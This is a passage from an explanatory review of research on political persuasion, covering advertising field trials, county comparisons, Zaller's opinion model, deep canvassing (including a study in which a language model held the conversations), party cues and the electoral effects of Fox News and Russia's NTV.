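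The study can't show whether anyone voted for a different candidate. Trump leaners who stayed home might have come to think less of him, or they might have lost enthusiasm. The researchers also had to leave out everyone over 55 because records were lost. Still, because $8.9 million of advertising had so little effect on turnout, Aggarwal and colleagues find it implausible that Russia's $150,000 of Facebook advertisements changed turnout enough to affect the 2016 result.

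Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) did measure votes, in a randomised trial of online advertisements using official precinct results. They estimated fairly precisely that the advertisements had only a small effect on the Democratic vote share. But they tested a much lighter campaign than Acronym's, with advertisements that appeared just over a million times in total, compared with about 1.5 billion times for Acronym's.

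### Why the estimates differ

| Study | Design | Sample | Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gerber and colleagues | Randomised television start dates and airtime | 18 Texas media markets, 2006 | Candidate's standing in polls | 4.7 points in weeks with advertising, −0.2 a week later |
| Coppock and colleagues | 59 survey experiments | 34,000 people, 2016 | Voting intention straight after viewing | 0.7 points (−0.7 to 2.1) |
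| Spenkuch and Toniatti | Neighbouring counties in different media markets | Presidential elections, 2004–12 | Official vote share | 0.25 points for 22 more advertisements seen |
| Sides and colleagues | Neighbouring counties in different media markets | Over 4,500 races, 2000–2018 | Official vote share | From 0.02 points (president) to 0.35 (state treasurer) for 100 more airings |
| Aggarwal and colleagues | Randomised online campaign | 2 million voters, 2020 | Official turnout | −0.06 points overall, with a 0.7-point gap between Biden and Trump leaners |
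| Coppock, Green and Porter | Randomised online advertisements | Voting precincts | Official vote share | Small |

The effects in the survey experiments and the county comparisons look similar, but they come from different numbers of viewings. One viewing in a survey moved voting intentions by 0.7 points. If 22 viewings at home had equal effects that added up, each moved the official result by about 0.01 points, roughly a sixtieth as much. The exact ratio is unreliable because the survey effect could be zero, but a large difference isn't surprising, since people in a survey have to sit through the advertisement.

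Decay probably explains some of the difference too, but the evidence on how fast effects fade is inconsistent. Sides and colleagues found that advertisements aired in the summer had no effect on election results, as we would expect from the Texas trial. But they also found that advertisements aired in September mattered about as much as those aired in October. If every effect disappeared within a week, the September advertisements should have had no effect by election day. Early voting may partly explain this, since even a brief effect counts if people vote before it fades. In Acronym's trial, the gap between Biden and Trump leaners was larger in early voting, at 1.0 points, although Aggarwal and colleagues treat that finding as exploratory.

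### How official results can reveal very small effects

Most trials are far too small to detect a change of a quarter of a percentage point, because a survey would need about 307,000 people in each group to measure votes that precisely. An official county result includes every ballot, so it has no sampling error. Counties differ for many reasons besides advertising, but researchers can remove most of those differences by comparing each county's result with its own past results and with its neighbour's.

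The differences in exposure are also much larger than in most trials. Sides and colleagues estimate that a single airing adds less than 0.0002 points to a presidential candidate's vote share, which is too little for any trial to detect. An advantage of 1,200 airings adds about 0.2 points, and advantages of that size are common enough across thousands of counties for researchers to detect a pattern. In both county studies, the effect grew roughly in proportion to the amount of advertising, and the larger study found diminishing returns only at very high levels.

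But a precise estimate can still be wrong if the counties differ in ways the researchers didn't measure. Before Sides and colleagues adjusted for where campaigns chose to advertise, 100 more airings in a presidential race appeared to add 0.158 points. Their border comparison reduced this to 0.018, so almost nine-tenths of the apparent effect was probably bias. A remaining bias about an eighth as large as the one they removed would account for the entire remaining effect. Both research teams checked for such bias by testing whether advertising predicted the results of earlier elections, which it could not have affected, and generally found that it did not. This makes a serious bias less likely, but random assignment would rule it out more firmly.

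Spenkuch and Toniatti present their findings as a challenge to the idea that campaigns have minimal effects, but a gain of a quarter of a point is well within Kalla and Broockman's estimated range for late campaign contact, −0.29 to 0.55 points. Both pairs could be right about the size of the effect and disagree only about whether to call it minimal.

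## Why do voters in general elections resist campaign messages?

An extra visit or advertisement late in an American general election changes very few votes, for at least six possible reasons. Voters may follow the party label, or they may already know all they care to know about the candidates. They may also have heard the other side's arguments. Some may never take in the message, and others may have seen so many that one more makes no difference. Or the message may draw attention to its subject only for a while.

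Several of these reasons could apply at once, but a better persuader could do more about some than others. Someone who throws away a dull leaflet might read a good one, but someone who would never vote for the party that sent it will ignore both.

### Zaller's model of opinion change

Most of these explanations fit into the receive-accept-sample model, which the political scientist John Zaller set out in his 1992 book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*. The model's basic unit is the "consideration", meaning any reason that might lead someone to favour one side.

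A person first has to receive a message, which means noticing it and taking it in. People who follow politics closely receive more messages, although an intense campaign also gets through to people who don't.

The person then accepts or rejects the message. People tend to resist arguments that conflict with their values or loyalties. But according to the axiom quoted in Masaryk University's *Zaller’s RAS Model*, they resist only if they know enough to see the conflict. A voter who doesn't realise that an argument comes from the other side has less reason to reject it.

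The last step is sampling. In the model from *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1992), people answer a pollster by averaging whichever considerations come to mind, and the ones they have thought about recently come to mind most easily. The model doesn't assume that most people have a settled opinion ready.

A simplified calculation shows why the same message can affect two people very differently. Suppose a voter holds $n$ considerations about a candidate, a share $p$ of them favourable, and answers a survey using one of them at random. If she accepts one more favourable consideration, the chance that she gives a favourable answer rises by

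$$\Delta = \frac{pn + 1}{n + 1} - p = \frac{1 - p}{n + 1}$$

A message that adds one consideration moves a voter with two on each side from 50% to 60%. The same message moves a voter with 20 on each side from 50% to 51.2%, about an eighth of the effect, even though she accepts it just as readily.

The voter with few considerations probably pays little attention to politics. To use invented percentages, if she has a 20% chance of receiving the message and a 70% chance of accepting it, the average effect on people like her is only 1.4 points. If the other voter has a 90% chance of receiving it and a 40% chance of accepting it, the average effect is 0.4 points. Campaigns therefore struggle to reach the people they could most easily persuade.

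The model has had mixed results in tests. Dobrzynska and Blais (2005), in *The RAS Model*, applied it to Canada's 1988 election, which was fought mainly over a free trade agreement with the United States. They used a survey of about 3,600 voters, with roughly 80 interviewed on each of the campaign's 47 days. As Zaller would predict, 65% of the most politically aware third of voters knew where the parties stood on ties with the United States, compared with 30% of the least aware third.

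The model did worse on acceptance. It predicts that more aware voters will match their opinions to their values and party better, but Dobrzynska and Blais found no sign of this. They estimated that, among people already inclined against the agreement, the probability of supporting it fell over the campaign by 66 percentage points for the least aware and 55 for the most aware. So a whole campaign may help people work out which side suits them, an effect that a trial of one extra visit would not detect. Dobrzynska and Blais also object that the model's predictions depend on how intense and familiar a message is. These terms are vague enough that a defender of the model can explain away almost any result.

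In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* (Zaller, 2012), Zaller still considered the core of the model sound but thought his earlier book had exaggerated how much leaders shape opinion. Politicians often choose positions they expect voters to like, so voters who seem to follow a leader may have held the underlying attitude all along. He added that leaders often don't try to change attitudes such as hatred of taxes. In those cases we can't tell whether persuasion would have failed.

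### Too little contact or too much

In the Working America trials, visits late in the campaign failed to persuade even people who had spoken to a canvasser. If voters resisted mainly because they never received the message, the visits should have had much larger effects on these people. Not receiving the message does explain well why people aren't persuaded by mail they don't open or advertisements they scroll past.

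The opposite explanation is that campaigns have already contacted voters too much. If so, effects should be larger among people they have rarely contacted. Kalla and Broockman doubt that this explains their canvassing results, because most voters in those races had received no other such visits.

This is good evidence that voters weren't tired of canvassers, but not that the arguments were new to them, because someone who has never met a canvasser may have heard the same case many times on television. It is also weaker evidence about mail and television advertising, which reach far more people than canvassers do.

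### Party labels

A party label is enough for even an inattentive voter to reject a message from the other side, and to decide how to vote if she hears nothing else. Kalla and Broockman argue that labels have become more decisive because fewer Americans are "cross-pressured", meaning that they agree with each party on different issues.

Survey data in Zaller's essay show that opinions on different issues now go together closely, though far from perfectly. Among the best-informed quarter of registered voters in 2008, 84% of those who wanted higher taxes on the rich also wanted few or no limits on abortion, compared with 27% of the rest. But 45% of the well-informed voters who supported government health care opposed a ban on handguns. Many people still disagree with their own side on some issue, though it may not be one that would change their vote.

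The same methods generally work better in elections without party labels, as they should if labels are the obstacle. There is much weaker evidence that partisans stop listening once they know which side an argument comes from. *Partisans’ receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues* (2023) describes a survey experiment with 48 messages on 24 policy issues. Some participants also learned that their own party's leader, Donald Trump or Joe Biden, took the opposite view. The leader's position often moved people more than the messages did, but there was no evidence that it made the messages less effective.

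These findings are compatible if a party label counts as many considerations in favour of one candidate. Suppose a Republican has 36 considerations in favour of her party's candidate and four in favour of the Democrat. One more for the Democrat raises the Democratic share from 10% to about 12%. But if she votes for whichever side has more, she would need 33 new pro-Democratic considerations to switch. A voter with three on one side and one on the other would need only three new ones. An argument can therefore move partisans' opinions by a normal amount and still change hardly any of their votes.

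Party labels could also produce small effects if most partisans have already returned to their own party by the autumn, leaving campaigns few wavering supporters to win back. However, Kalla and Broockman found no clear evidence that when campaign contact works, it does so by winning back partisans.

### What voters already know

Kalla and Broockman argue that by election day, voters have come across most of the relevant information in the media and remembered what they care about. In their view, a leaflet is unlikely to make people remember a fact they have ignored for weeks. They don't claim that voters are well informed.

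The two researchers used the 2020 presidential election to test this explanation against simple party loyalty. Trump had dominated the news for years, while Biden had been much less visible since leaving the vice-presidency. If partisans just reject whatever they don't want to hear, messages about either man should fail. If voters instead learn from messages, those about Biden should have larger effects, because voters knew less about him. Messages with specific facts should also do better than vague ones.

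Kalla and Broockman wrote or adapted more than 400 messages and tested them in survey experiments. In a later essay, *What's better than calling Trump weird?*, they report that attacks on Trump had little effect, while messages both for and against Biden were much more persuasive. Messages about Biden worked better when they were more specific. Much of the persuasion came from partisans moving towards the other party's candidate, which is hard to explain if party loyalty makes people immune to argument.

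People who read attacks saying Trump had done badly in some area rated him lower in that area, so they had taken in the message and at least partly believed it. But their overall opinion of him hardly changed. The formula above gives the same pattern, since someone who already has 40 considerations about Trump can accept another one and barely change their overall opinion.

Comparing Trump and Biden gives imperfect evidence that information matters, because they differed in much more than how well voters knew them. Opinions of Trump may have been unusually fixed for other reasons. The advantage of specific messages is better evidence, because it doesn't depend on comparing the two men.

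Broockman and Kalla repeated the exercise in early August 2024 as advisers to Democratic consultants. More than 100,000 Americans watched either one of 76 video advertisements or an unrelated one, then said how they planned to vote. Attacks on Trump moved a few of his supporters to indifference but won no votes for Kamala Harris, while advertisements that praised Harris increased her support. In another survey, half of swing-state voters didn't know she opposed cuts to Social Security, the public pension programme, so even a standard Democratic position was new information to many people.

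This suggests that the 2018 argument that voters had already absorbed the information campaigns offer was too pessimistic, at least for newer candidates. Voters lacked basic facts and responded when they heard them. But they heard these facts in a survey three months before the election, answered immediately, and saw no reply from Trump's campaign. Broockman and Kalla acknowledge that an idea that tests well might not win votes once the other side has attacked it.

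In an interview that Thompson published as *The Four Biggest Myths About Political Persuasion*, Broockman also uses prior knowledge to explain why campaign contact works less well as election day approaches. The 2016 advertising experiments by Coppock and colleagues don't clearly fit this account, because effects were similar in the primary season and the general election. But the average effect was so small that the experiments could easily have missed a decline.

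### Rival messages and fading attention

Rival campaigns can make persuasion harder even if neither responds directly to the other. The voter with two considerations on each side starts at 50%, and one more message would move her by 10 points. If the campaigns each give her ten more considerations, she has 12 on each side and is still at 50%, but one more message now moves her by only 2 points. If only one campaign had reached her, 12 of her 14 considerations, or 86%, would favour its candidate.

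Randomised trials don't rule out this kind of dilution, because the treatment and control groups have each heard from both sides for months. Nickerson and Rogers (2020) add in *Campaigns Influence Election Outcomes Less than You Think* that tests of isolated messages often happen before voters' party loyalties are fully active.

Competition alone isn't enough to block persuasion, since campaigns still persuaded voters on contested ballot measures in Oregon. Competition seems to limit persuasion more when voters can also use party labels to decide.

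Competition also weakens messages that work by making an issue come to mind more readily. A visit about health care might make a voter think about health care for a few days without telling her anything new. Kalla and Broockman cite experiments in which hearing both sides often eliminated such effects, because people then had in mind all the considerations they thought relevant. They also cite Leeper and Slothuus, who found that new information could change attitudes but emphasising parts of it afterwards did little.

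On this account, contact should have a brief effect early in the year and almost none in October, when news coverage has already brought the main issues to mind. The field trials roughly fit that pattern, but they don't prove that salience is responsible, because people can also forget new facts. A stronger test would compare how long the effects of reminders and of new information last.

### Which obstacles a better message could overcome

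A better message can be thought of as one that counts for more than an ordinary consideration. If it counts as much as $w$ ordinary ones, the change in the formula becomes

$$\Delta = \frac{w(1 - p)}{n + w}$$

An ordinary message adds 1.2 points for the voter with 20 considerations on each side, and a message with five times as much weight would add 5.6. In this model, prior knowledge makes persuasion harder but doesn't set a fixed ceiling on it. But nobody knows how large a message's weight, $w$, can get in a real campaign, and voters who distrust campaigns may give even a good argument little weight.

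| Explanation | Could a better message overcome it? | What else could? |
|---|---|---|
| The party label settles the choice | Mostly only for voters already close to switching | An election without party labels |
| Voters already know what they care to know | Yes, if it tells them something new that matters to them | An earlier start or a less familiar candidate |
| Rival messages offset it | Partly, if it is much stronger than theirs | The absence of rivals |
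| People don't receive it | Partly, if it holds their attention | More exposure |
| Voters have had too much contact | Possibly, if it differs from what they have already heard | An earlier start or fewer other messages |
| Raised salience fades | Not by emphasis alone, though a new reason might last longer | Repetition close to the vote, with little competition |

The 2020 experiments are the best evidence here that there may be a limit to how much better messages can persuade voters. Kalla and Broockman tried hundreds of messages about Trump, including specific claims that voters hadn't heard. They think these failed because even the new facts didn't surprise anyone. A more skilful writer would have faced the same problem. But every participant assigned to a given message got the same short text, which couldn't be adapted to what each person already knew or doubted. The experiments therefore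 show a limit on short, fixed messages about an extremely familiar politician, and most candidates are much less familiar than Trump.

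## Why do opinions on issues move more easily than votes?

A vote combines a person's opinions on many issues with loyalty to a party, so people can change their minds about one policy and still vote the same way. In experiments that the political scientist Alexander Coppock ran in 2016 with Hill and Vavreck, the average presidential advertisement moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points. Coppock (2019), in a draft of *Persuasion in Parallel*, put the typical effect of an op-ed, video or research summary on policy opinions at about 5 points. Both figures come from survey experiments, so the usual gap between surveys and real campaigns doesn't fully explain the difference. But the messages and participants differed, so the ratio of seven to one is only a rough guide.

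### Opposing groups move in the same direction

In his 2022 book, Coppock argues that the same information moves Democrats and Republicans in the same direction and by roughly the same amount. His evidence comes from survey experiments (23, according to a 2021 draft).

In one of these studies, about 1,000 Americans recruited online and a separate group of policy professionals rated their support for a flat income tax from 1 to 7. Some had first read an op-ed by Senator Rand Paul proposing a 14.5% rate. Among people who hadn't read it, the two parties differed by more than a point in the online sample and by about 2.5 points among the professionals. The op-ed raised support by between half a point and a full point in both parties and both samples, so the parties disagreed about as much as before.

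Some theories, including Zaller's model as Coppock reads it, allow for arguments that push opponents further away, but Coppock found no example of this in his experiments. He did find that effects faded, with a third to a half of the average effect left after ten days. The op-eds' effects lasted longer. Yale Alumni Magazine's *Influencers* reports that they were only slightly weaker after 30 days, but adds that it is impossible to say whether the op-eds would change anyone's vote.

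### Deep canvassing

In deep canvassing, a canvasser asks about a voter's own experiences, listens without criticising and shares a relevant personal story. The canvasser hopes the voter will work out for herself what the stories imply. Kalla and Broockman (2019) argue in *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation* that people resist ordinary arguments partly because giving way means admitting they were wrong, and that a story is harder to argue with than a claim.

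Broockman and Kalla (2016), in *Durably reducing transphobia*, tested the method in Miami, where the county had banned discrimination against transgender people in December 2014 and campaigners feared a backlash. They recruited 1,825 registered voters to a survey that didn't mention canvassing, then randomly assigned half to a conversation about transgender people and half to one about recycling. In the conversation about transgender people, which lasted about ten minutes, canvassers asked voters about a time when someone had judged them for being different and encouraged them to see a parallel with transgender people's lives.

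501 people came to the door. The conversation about transgender people warmed voters' feelings towards them by about 10 points on a "feeling thermometer", a scale that usually runs from 0 to 100. By comparison, Americans' feelings towards gay men and lesbians warmed by 8.5 points between 1998 and 2012. Both Democrats and Republicans were still more accepting three months after the conversation.

The evidence on the anti-discrimination law is weaker. Three days and three weeks after the visits, the two groups supported it equally. Broockman and Kalla suspected that many people in the recycling group didn't know what "transgender" meant, so they registered their reasons in advance and added a definition starting with the six-week survey. Voters who had discussed transgender people were then 0.36 points more supportive on a seven-point scale. The gap was 0.40 points just after everyone watched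 an advertisement attacking such laws, and 0.30 points at three months. Those last two results are statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which is more lenient because it covers effects in only one direction.

In a 2018 trial about unauthorised immigrants, Kalla and Broockman compared two versions of the conversation. In both, canvassers argued for more welcoming policies and corrected common misconceptions, but only one included the exchange of stories. The canvassers reached 2,374 people in Tennessee and two parts of California, including a comparison group who talked briefly about something else. The trial ran during that year's midterm campaign, when Trump was repeatedly warning about a caravan of migrants.

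The version with stories improved attitudes by an average of 0.08 standard deviations across surveys taken from four days to several months later. If attitudes follow a bell curve, that would move a typical person from the 50th percentile to the 53rd. The version with stories also raised the share of welcoming policies that people strongly supported from 29% to 33%. The share they supported at all rose by only 2.2 points, and chance could just about explain that gain. Arguments alone had an effect of 0.02 standard deviations, indistinguishable from zero.

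That null result may be consistent with Coppock's finding that arguments persuade almost everyone a little. His typical effect is a tenth of a standard deviation immediately after the message. If a third to a half of that lasts ten days, 0.03 to 0.05 standard deviations remain, which isn't far from what Kalla and Broockman found. Stories may therefore matter mainly because their effects last. The conversations with stories also averaged 11 minutes, compared with 5 for those without, though in another trial the researchers found no sign that longer conversations worked better.

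They ran that trial and one more on prejudice against transgender people. A video of someone else's story worked about as well on its own (0.08) as it did when canvassers and voters also shared their own experiences. Phone conversations had a smaller effect (0.04). These effects are all well below the 0.16 from Miami, but they suggest the method doesn't depend on an in-person visit from a canvasser with the right life story.

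### Deep canvassing by AI

An AI has no life story of its own, but it can tell other people's stories. Costello, Pennycook and colleagues randomly assigned 1,108 US adults to talk with a language model about either immigration or their taste in smartphones (*Deep Canvassing Using AI Reduces Prejudice Toward Undocumented Immigrants*). Immediately afterwards, the immigration conversation had reduced prejudice by 0.12 standard deviations and increased support for pro-immigration policies by 0.14.

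Five weeks later, during the 2024 election campaign, prejudice was still 2.56 points lower on a 100-point scale. In their summary, the researchers don't report a similar lasting effect on policy opinions, so the lasting effect may be limited to feelings about immigrants.

These immediate effects look slightly larger than those of the human canvassers, who changed policy opinions by 0.11 standard deviations in the first survey after their visits. But this doesn't show that the AI was more persuasive, because its participants had signed up for a study and answered immediately, while the canvassers knocked unannounced and their first survey began four days later.

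Costello and colleagues also analysed the transcripts. Attitudes changed most in conversations where the AI asked about the participant's experience of immigration, the participant admitted to having none, and the AI told a specific immigrant's story. Exchanges that only conveyed information didn't predict change. This fits the human trial but is weaker evidence, because nobody randomised which conversations went this way. People who readily admit they have no experience may be easier to persuade anyway.

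In *Deep canvassing with automated conversational agents*, Offer-Westort, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried a simpler system over social media. Their program detected what a person was talking about and sent a relevant message from a prepared set, including stories about transgender people. Their adjusted estimates showed a reduction in prejudice, but people dropped out of the treatment and control groups at different rates. If those who left were the ones the program had failed to persuade, it would look more effective than it was. When the researchers allowed for this, the range of possible effects included zero.

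### Why a changed opinion rarely changes a vote

Suppose every voter has a score from 0 to 100 and votes Republican if it is above 50. Party loyalty makes up 60% of the score, and each of eight issues makes up 5%:

$$V = 0.6P + 0.05(x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_8)$$

$P$ runs from 0 for a completely loyal Democrat to 100 for a completely loyal Republican, and each $x$ is an opinion on one issue, on the same scale. The weights are invented to show how the arithmetic works.

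A Republican with a loyalty of 90 and an opinion of 60 on every issue has a score of 54 + 24 = 78. If a conversation moves her 10 points towards the Democrats on immigration, her score falls to 77.5. Even if she agreed completely with the Democrats on all eight issues, her score would be 54 and she would still vote Republican.

The only people who switch are those whose scores start just above 50, by no more than half a point. Suppose 10% of the electorate have scores between 40 and 60, spread evenly, so that each point of the scale contains 0.5% of voters. A 10-point shift by everyone on one issue then changes

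$$0.05 \times 10 \times 0.5\% = 0.25\%$$

of votes, or one in 400.

Some voters give one issue much more weight than the rest. The abortion-rights group in Oregon's 2008 Senate race won over voters like this without having to change their opinions on abortion. But a campaign that makes the whole public a little more favourable to immigration, for example, mostly persuades people whose votes don't depend on that issue.

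Party loyalty can also shape people's opinions on issues. For his 2012 book, *Follow the Leader?*, Lenz used repeated interviews with the same voters in the United States, Britain, Canada and the Netherlands. He concluded that voters rarely switch to the politician who agrees with them on an issue, even when that issue becomes prominent. More often, they choose a politician first and then adopt that politician's views. They do judge politicians on performance, including the state of the economy.

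*How do voters form their political preferences* (Cambridge University Press, 2023) gives free trade as an example. Republicans had traditionally supported it, but after Trump campaigned for trade protection in 2016, many turned against it while staying loyal to the party.

Lenz gives a simpler example in YouGov's *Informed voters should see psychiatrists*. In a 2012 poll, 74% of people who thought abortion should always be legal approved of Barack Obama's handling of the war in Afghanistan, compared with 14% of those who thought it should never be. The pattern appeared only among the roughly 60% who knew where the candidates and parties stood on abortion. Lenz argues that voters must have been following a candidate on at least one of these issues. But people who know the parties' positions also follow politics more closely, and may have more consistent opinions for other reasons. A single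 poll can't distinguish between these explanations, so his repeated interviews are much better evidence.

Issues carry little weight in the vote, and if Lenz is right, persuasion on them may also wear off before the election. A Republican whom a canvasser wins over on immigration will keep hearing her party's position and may return to it. But the deep canvassing trials show that such changes of opinion can last a few months, even during a campaign.

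### Whether party leaders override arguments

In the experiment with 48 policy messages, people were no less open to an argument when they knew that their party's leader disagreed with it. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand surveyed more than 5,000 people who had voted for their own party's candidate, Trump or Biden, in 2020 (MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, *Have we become too partisan to be swayed*). On each issue, participants saw the leader's position, an argument against it, both or neither. Some Trump voters, for example, read that waterboarding rarely produces useful intelligence, with or without a reminder that Trump had endorsed such techniques. Brailey and Kelly reanalysed the experiment and found that the results held up (*A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*, 2024).

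But the leader's position can still outweigh the argument. If an argument raises support for a policy by 4 points and the leader's opposition lowers it by 6, someone who encounters both ends up 2 points less supportive, even though the argument had its full effect. The leaders' positions in the experiment also came without reasons, whereas in real politics leaders and sympathetic media give many.

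Party cues are therefore a powerful kind of persuasion. *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking* cites an experiment by Hill and Huber in which people who learned how each party had voted on a bill moved towards their own party's position. Unlike the arguments in Coppock's book, these cues push the two parties' supporters apart. Coppock (2025), in *The Effects of Party Cues Are Not the Effects of Partisanship*, notes that a party's endorsement raises support for a policy among its own partisans and lowers it among the other party's.

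Coppock's book mostly sets aside cues like these, and the political scientist John Sides thinks this limits what we can learn from it about real politics. In Coppock, Mutz and colleagues (2023), *Conversation Among Critics*, Sides points out that on many issues the parties' opinions haven't moved in parallel, and asks how much of politics consists of group cues. Andrew Little replies that the parties could also diverge because their supporters hear different information. He suggests that a cue might have little further effect once people know it, while a persuader can keep finding new arguments.

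The size of cue effects outside experiments is uncertain too. In *The effect of real-news party cues*, Skytte took 70 real news articles about political proposals and showed 12,177 Americans versions with or without the parties' positions. The cues had mostly modest effects on opinion. Some readers may already have known the parties' positions when the article left them out, which could have made the measured effects smaller.

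But if cues turn out to be stronger than arguments, that would show that partisans' own leaders can change their opinions more easily than an outsider can, not that those opinions are fixed.

### Where opinion on one issue decides the outcome

In a referendum, the issue that carried 5% of the weight in the earlier example could carry all of it. If voters' opinions on that issue are spread around 50 as their overall scores were, a 10-point shift would change 5% of votes instead of 0.25%. Real referendums also involve party cues and opposing campaigns, but persuasion has been easier on ballot measures, with an average effect of about 3 points in the pooled American studies.

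The organizers of the Miami canvassing had this kind of vote in mind. In November 2015, voters in Houston rejected their city's anti-discrimination law after opponents ran a campaign portraying transgender women as a danger to girls in public toilets. Observers thought the campaign contributed to the result.

The immigration trial gives a rough idea of how many votes deep canvassing could add. Canvassing increased support for welcoming policies by 2.2 points among people who came to the door, and canvassers reached about 30% of those they were assigned to visit. If each change of opinion became a vote, a campaign that visited every voter's home once would gain about 0.7 points. That could decide a close referendum, but it would take a very large number of canvassers. An AI could hold the conversations more cheaply, if people were willing to talk to it.

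Persuading the public might also put pressure on legislators. Kuipers, in *The effect of politicians’ positions on constituent opinion in the U.S*, describes the conventional view that voters will remove politicians who defy their opinions. But on Lenz's account, few voters would punish a legislator for ignoring them on one issue, and some would come to agree with the legislator instead. A shift in opinion would then matter mainly if legislators overestimate the risk of being punished, or if the people persuaded also vote in primaries, where they can't use party labels to choose between candidates.

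## What happens when voters hear only one side?

Voters who get most of their political information from one side can be swayed more than trials of late campaign contact suggest. In Russia's 1999 parliamentary election, the government's party did almost nine points better in areas that could not receive the only national television channel independent of the government. Competition between campaigns therefore explains part of why effects are small in American general elections. It's hard to say how much, because people who hear only one side usually also hear it for longer, trust it more, or have weaker party loyalties.

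### When the other side replies

Researchers can test the effect of competition directly by showing people opposing "frames", which are ways of presenting an issue that stress one consideration over others. Chong and Druckman (2007) did this in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies*, with frames about a plan to limit urban growth and about an extremist group's right to hold a rally. Some participants read a frame from one side, and others read frames from both.

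Chong and Druckman found that a strong frame moved opinion when people read it alone. When people also read an equally strong frame from the other side, the two effects roughly cancelled out. A strong frame still moved opinion when the opposing frame was weak, and the quality of a frame mattered more than how often people saw it. The researchers concluded that competition alters the influence of framing but doesn't eliminate it.

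So rival campaigns cancel each other out only if they are about equally persuasive. If one had much better arguments, it could gain support even from people who heard both. But participants in these experiments read both sides within minutes. In a real campaign, the reply may come weeks later or never reach the same person. To study such cases, researchers have to look for places where one side had an advantage by accident.

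### The spread of Fox News

Rupert Murdoch launched Fox News, a conservative American news channel, in October 1996. Cable companies had limited room for new channels and adopted it at different times, so many towns had it by the 2000 election while their neighbours did not. *The Fox News Effect* (DellaVigna and Kaplan, 2007) compared the change in the presidential vote between 1996 and 2000 across 9,256 towns. The Republican share rose 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns that had the channel.

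These towns hadn't been moving towards the Republicans before Fox News arrived, which makes it less likely that the channel went to places that were already changing. But an earlier draft of the paper found no effect, so the result seems sensitive to the data and method.

With the adjustment for new voters, the persuasion rate is

$$f = \frac{v_T - v_C}{e_T - e_C} \times \frac{t_T\,t_C}{d}$$

Here $v$ is the Republican share of the two-party vote, $t$ is turnout, and $d$ is the share of adults who would have voted Democratic. As before, $e$ is exposure, and $T$ and $C$ mark the towns with and without the channel. Turnout was 56% and $d$ was 30.6%, so the second fraction is about 1.02 and barely changes the result. In one version of the analysis, the vote effect was 0.42 points and the difference in viewing was 12.7 points, which gives a persuasion rate of 3.4%, while another version gives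 8.3%.

Those rates are based on everyone who recalled watching Fox News in the past week. Counting only people who watched for at least half an hour makes the audience much smaller and raises the rate to between 11% and 28%. The number of extra votes is the same either way. In a later chapter, *The Political Impact of Media Bias*, DellaVigna and Kaplan put their main estimate at 4% to 8% of the audience.

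The effect of Fox News was smaller in towns with more cable channels, as we would expect if competition weakens persuasion. Fox News also raised the Republican share in Senate races by about 0.7 points, although it barely covered most of those races. In the study by Sides and colleagues, television advertisements for one office did not help the party's candidates for other offices, so a news channel may change how people see a whole party in a way that advertisements don't. Some of the Republican gain came from higher turnout, particularly among conservatives in Democratic areas.

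*Bias in Cable News* (Martin and Yurukoglu, 2017) used a different accident, the channel number each cable system gave Fox News. People watch a channel more when its number is low, and these numbers weren't related to the local characteristics that predict viewing and voting. Among people who watched an extra 2.5 minutes of Fox News a week because of its channel number, the Republican vote share rose by 0.3 percentage points.

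They then used a model to estimate what would have happened without the channel. According to The Emory Wheel, a student newspaper at Martin's university, Fox News accounted for 0.46 points of the Republican vote in 2000, 3.59 in 2004 and 6.34 in 2008. The 2008 figure is far larger than any estimate for advertising in a presidential race, but much less certain than the 0.3 points, because the model has to extrapolate from a few extra minutes a week to the hours that regular viewers spend watching.

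Minute for minute, Fox News doesn't seem to have been more persuasive than advertising. In the border comparison by Spenkuch and Toniatti, 22 extra 30-second advertisements, or 11 minutes of viewing, gained a candidate about a quarter of a point. An extra 2.5 minutes of Fox News a week, or about 21 minutes over the last two months of a campaign, had an effect of almost the same size. The channel's advantage is that people choose to watch it for hours, all year round, whereas no campaign can get them to watch hours of its advertisements.

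### Independent television in Russia

Most Russians could receive several national channels in 1999, but only NTV was independent of the government. Its signal reached about three-quarters of the population, and the gaps in coverage were largely accidental after adjusting for other differences between areas. *Media and Political Persuasion* (Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya, 2011) compared areas that could receive NTV with similar areas that could not.

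NTV reduced the government party's vote by 8.9 points and raised the combined vote for the main opposition parties by 6.3 points. It also reduced turnout by 3.8 points, so some people who would have voted for the government apparently stayed home. DellaVigna and Gentzkow put the persuasion rate for the opposition vote at about 8%, similar to the higher estimate for Fox News, which is based on everyone who recalled watching. NTV had a much larger effect on the result than Fox News did, partly because so many people watched it. In a survey of 1,148 people, Enikolopov and colleagues found that 73% could receive NTV and 61% watched it.

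In an earlier version of the paper, Enikolopov and colleagues reported that NTV had less effect on people who knew more about politics or had other sources of political news. It had more effect on retired people, who watched more television. People who watched NTV were more likely to vote for the opposition after the researchers accounted for how those people had planned to vote a month earlier.

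This fits the idea that a channel matters most to people who depend on it. But Russian voters also had much weaker party loyalties than Americans. Unity, the government's party, was only a few months old. A month before the election, 11% of people in the researchers' survey data intended to vote for it, and 28% later said they had. An American party could not plausibly gain that much support in a month, whatever was on television. The 8.9 points therefore reflect new parties as well as one-sided news, and the study can't separate their effects.

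### Advertising that spilled over from battleground states

The United States has a cleaner test of one-sided messages, because the people being compared had the same parties and candidates to choose from. Some of the advertising meant for a battleground state reaches people in neighbouring states that neither side is contesting, as in the Illinois county served by St. Louis stations. Huber and Arceneaux (2007), in *Identifying the Persuasive Effects of Presidential Advertising*, studied these people during the 2000 election. Some of them happened to see many more advertisements for one candidate than for the other, and they received few of the visits and phone calls that campaigns use in battleground states.

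Huber and Arceneaux matched advertising records to a large national survey. They found strong evidence that lopsided advertising changed which candidate people preferred, but little evidence that people learned from the advertisements or became more likely to vote. This suggests that an advertising advantage can change opinions even in a presidential race with familiar party labels.

However, the study relied on what people told interviewers, perhaps soon after they saw the advertisements. Spenkuch and Toniatti used official results and found only a small gain from an imbalance in advertising. An advertiser seems to benefit when the opponent is absent, but winning even one point in a presidential race takes a very large imbalance.

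### Paying Fox News viewers to watch CNN

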